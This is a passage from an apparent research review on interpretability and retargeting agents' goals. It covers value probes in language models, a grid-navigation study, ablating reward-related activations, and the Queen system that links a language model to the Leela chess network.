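Although the probe was trained only on choices between tasks, it also gave true statements clearly higher scores than false ones in both models. The simplest explanation is that a helpful assistant prefers true statements. But Gilg and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of another language model, in which a single direction influenced both value judgements and judgements of whether statements were true. If that holds more widely, an edit meant to change what a model favours could also change what it accepts as fact.

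Anthropic reports that directions for emotion concepts in its model Claude predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred, and that steering with a pleasant emotion while Claude read an option made it favour that option more.

### Value that the model doesn't act on

A general agent may also contain a good estimate of value without using it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models navigate a 5×5 grid in which they could see only the adjacent squares. The models often moved back and forth between the same squares, even though a linear probe on their activations could identify the best move given what the model had seen so far. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the model's choice was wrong in 34 to 58% of situations, while the reverse happened in less than 2%.

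The probe might be computing the best move from the model's representation of the map, rather than reading a value the model has computed. Luo and colleagues give some evidence against a crude version of this. The probe did well even where the agent had to take a detour, so it was not just measuring the distance to the goal in rows and columns.

Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. A second direction influenced choices more reliably, especially in later layers. It was learned from how activations change when one action becomes better than another, for example when a square on the grid is free instead of blocked. Combining the probe with this second direction raised one model's average reward in a simulated online shop from 0.358 to 0.452, out of a possible 1. The direction that best reveals an agent's evaluation may therefore be the wrong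 one to edit when retargeting the agent. These edits also only helped the models with the task they already had.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried removing value information instead. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, found the 1% of numbers in a layer that the probe relied on most, and set them to zero. In one test, this lowered the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while removing a random 1% did not lower it. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed much less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

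That pattern looks like a separation between knowledge and evaluation, but Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The numbers they removed may simply be unusually large ones that many calculations depend on. And a forecast of whether an answer will be correct is an estimate of value, not a goal. Removing it made the model worse at mathematics without giving it a different goal.

### A language model that reads a chess network

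Queen, a system from Princeton University, joins a general language model with little or no chess training to a version of Leela's network with 240 million weights. The combined system can choose moves and explain them in words. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected the two networks with new layers that let the language model read activations from successive layers of Leela.

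The researchers first kept both networks fixed and trained the connection between them, along with new entries in the language model's vocabulary for squares and pieces. They trained these on questions about where pieces stood, which moves were legal and what attacked what, first in the current position and then after up to eight further moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions. The researchers removed any explanations with illegal moves or mistakes and trained the system on the rest. The system then improved over seven rounds by analysing the positions after its own candidate moves and learning from the combined explanations.

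Queen finished with an estimated rating of 2,697 on the Lichess scale, compared with 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,730 for the median grandmaster. To find out how much this depended on Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues tested an early version, before the seven rounds of improvement:

| Early version | Elo | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,782 | 73.9% |
| Leela replaced by a written list of the pieces | 514 | 9.7% |
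| Leela kept, but no training on board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

Removing Leela therefore lowered the rating from 1,782 to 514, not from 2,697. A model that loses all 32 of its test games is assigned 514, the minimum, so its true rating could be lower. Some of the drop may come from losing the connecting layers, which were removed along with Leela.

A language model can evidently use what a chess network has learned for tasks the network was never trained on, such as listing the pieces that defend a square. But the last row of the table shows that this knowledge is of very little use until another part of the system has learned to read it. Giving a trained agent a new goal would likewise require some part of the system to learn to read what the agent already knows.

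The language model in Queen may take more than facts from Leela, because the connection could also carry Leela's preferences among moves. Those preferences were already good enough for strong play. Jenner and colleagues mention a Lichess bot that had reached ratings above 2,600 using only the policy of a somewhat smaller Leela network. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, which Bhaskar and colleagues take as a sign that it isn't simply copying. But its choice was among Leela's top five in 85.3% of the positions, so it could still be relying on Leela to identify the good moves.

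Stockfish brings the goal of winning into Queen's training a second time, because the researchers used it to discard explanations that recommended worse moves. Bhaskar and colleagues did not try keeping Leela and the connection while replacing Stockfish with a judge of losing chess. If such a system became strong with little training, that would show Leela's knowledge is useful for a goal it was never trained on.

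### Where the comparison with board games weakens

A chess engine trains for one fixed reward, so its training doesn't reward storing knowledge in a form that other goals could use. Language models first learn to predict text by people with many different aims, then learn to follow many different instructions. A general agent's heuristics therefore probably depend less on one goal than a chess engine's do. But later training can narrow an agent again, as it did with the search agents that kept answering the old question.

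Board games also have exact rules and an exact goal. Except in programs like MuZero, the search uses the game's actual rules to work out what each move leads to. A few lines of code can define winning and losing, so a researcher who edits a chess engine's goal can test the edit by letting the engine play. No comparable code exists to define or check success for a general agent told to respect people's wishes, and the agent's predictions of what will happen may be wrong. These differences make retargeting look easier in games than it would be in a general agent, although the games' single reward has the opposite effect.

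The networks also differ in size. The maze and Craftax agents had a few million weights each and Queen's copy of Leela a few hundred million, compared with 27 billion in Gemma and 122 billion in Qwen. A larger network has more room to keep its knowledge and preferences apart, but also to hold separate sets of preferences for different situations. Gilg and colleagues raise this as one possible reason their steering worked in Gemma but not in Qwen. Qwen also has a different architecture, in which only some parts of the network are active for each word, so the comparison can't show whether size was the cause.
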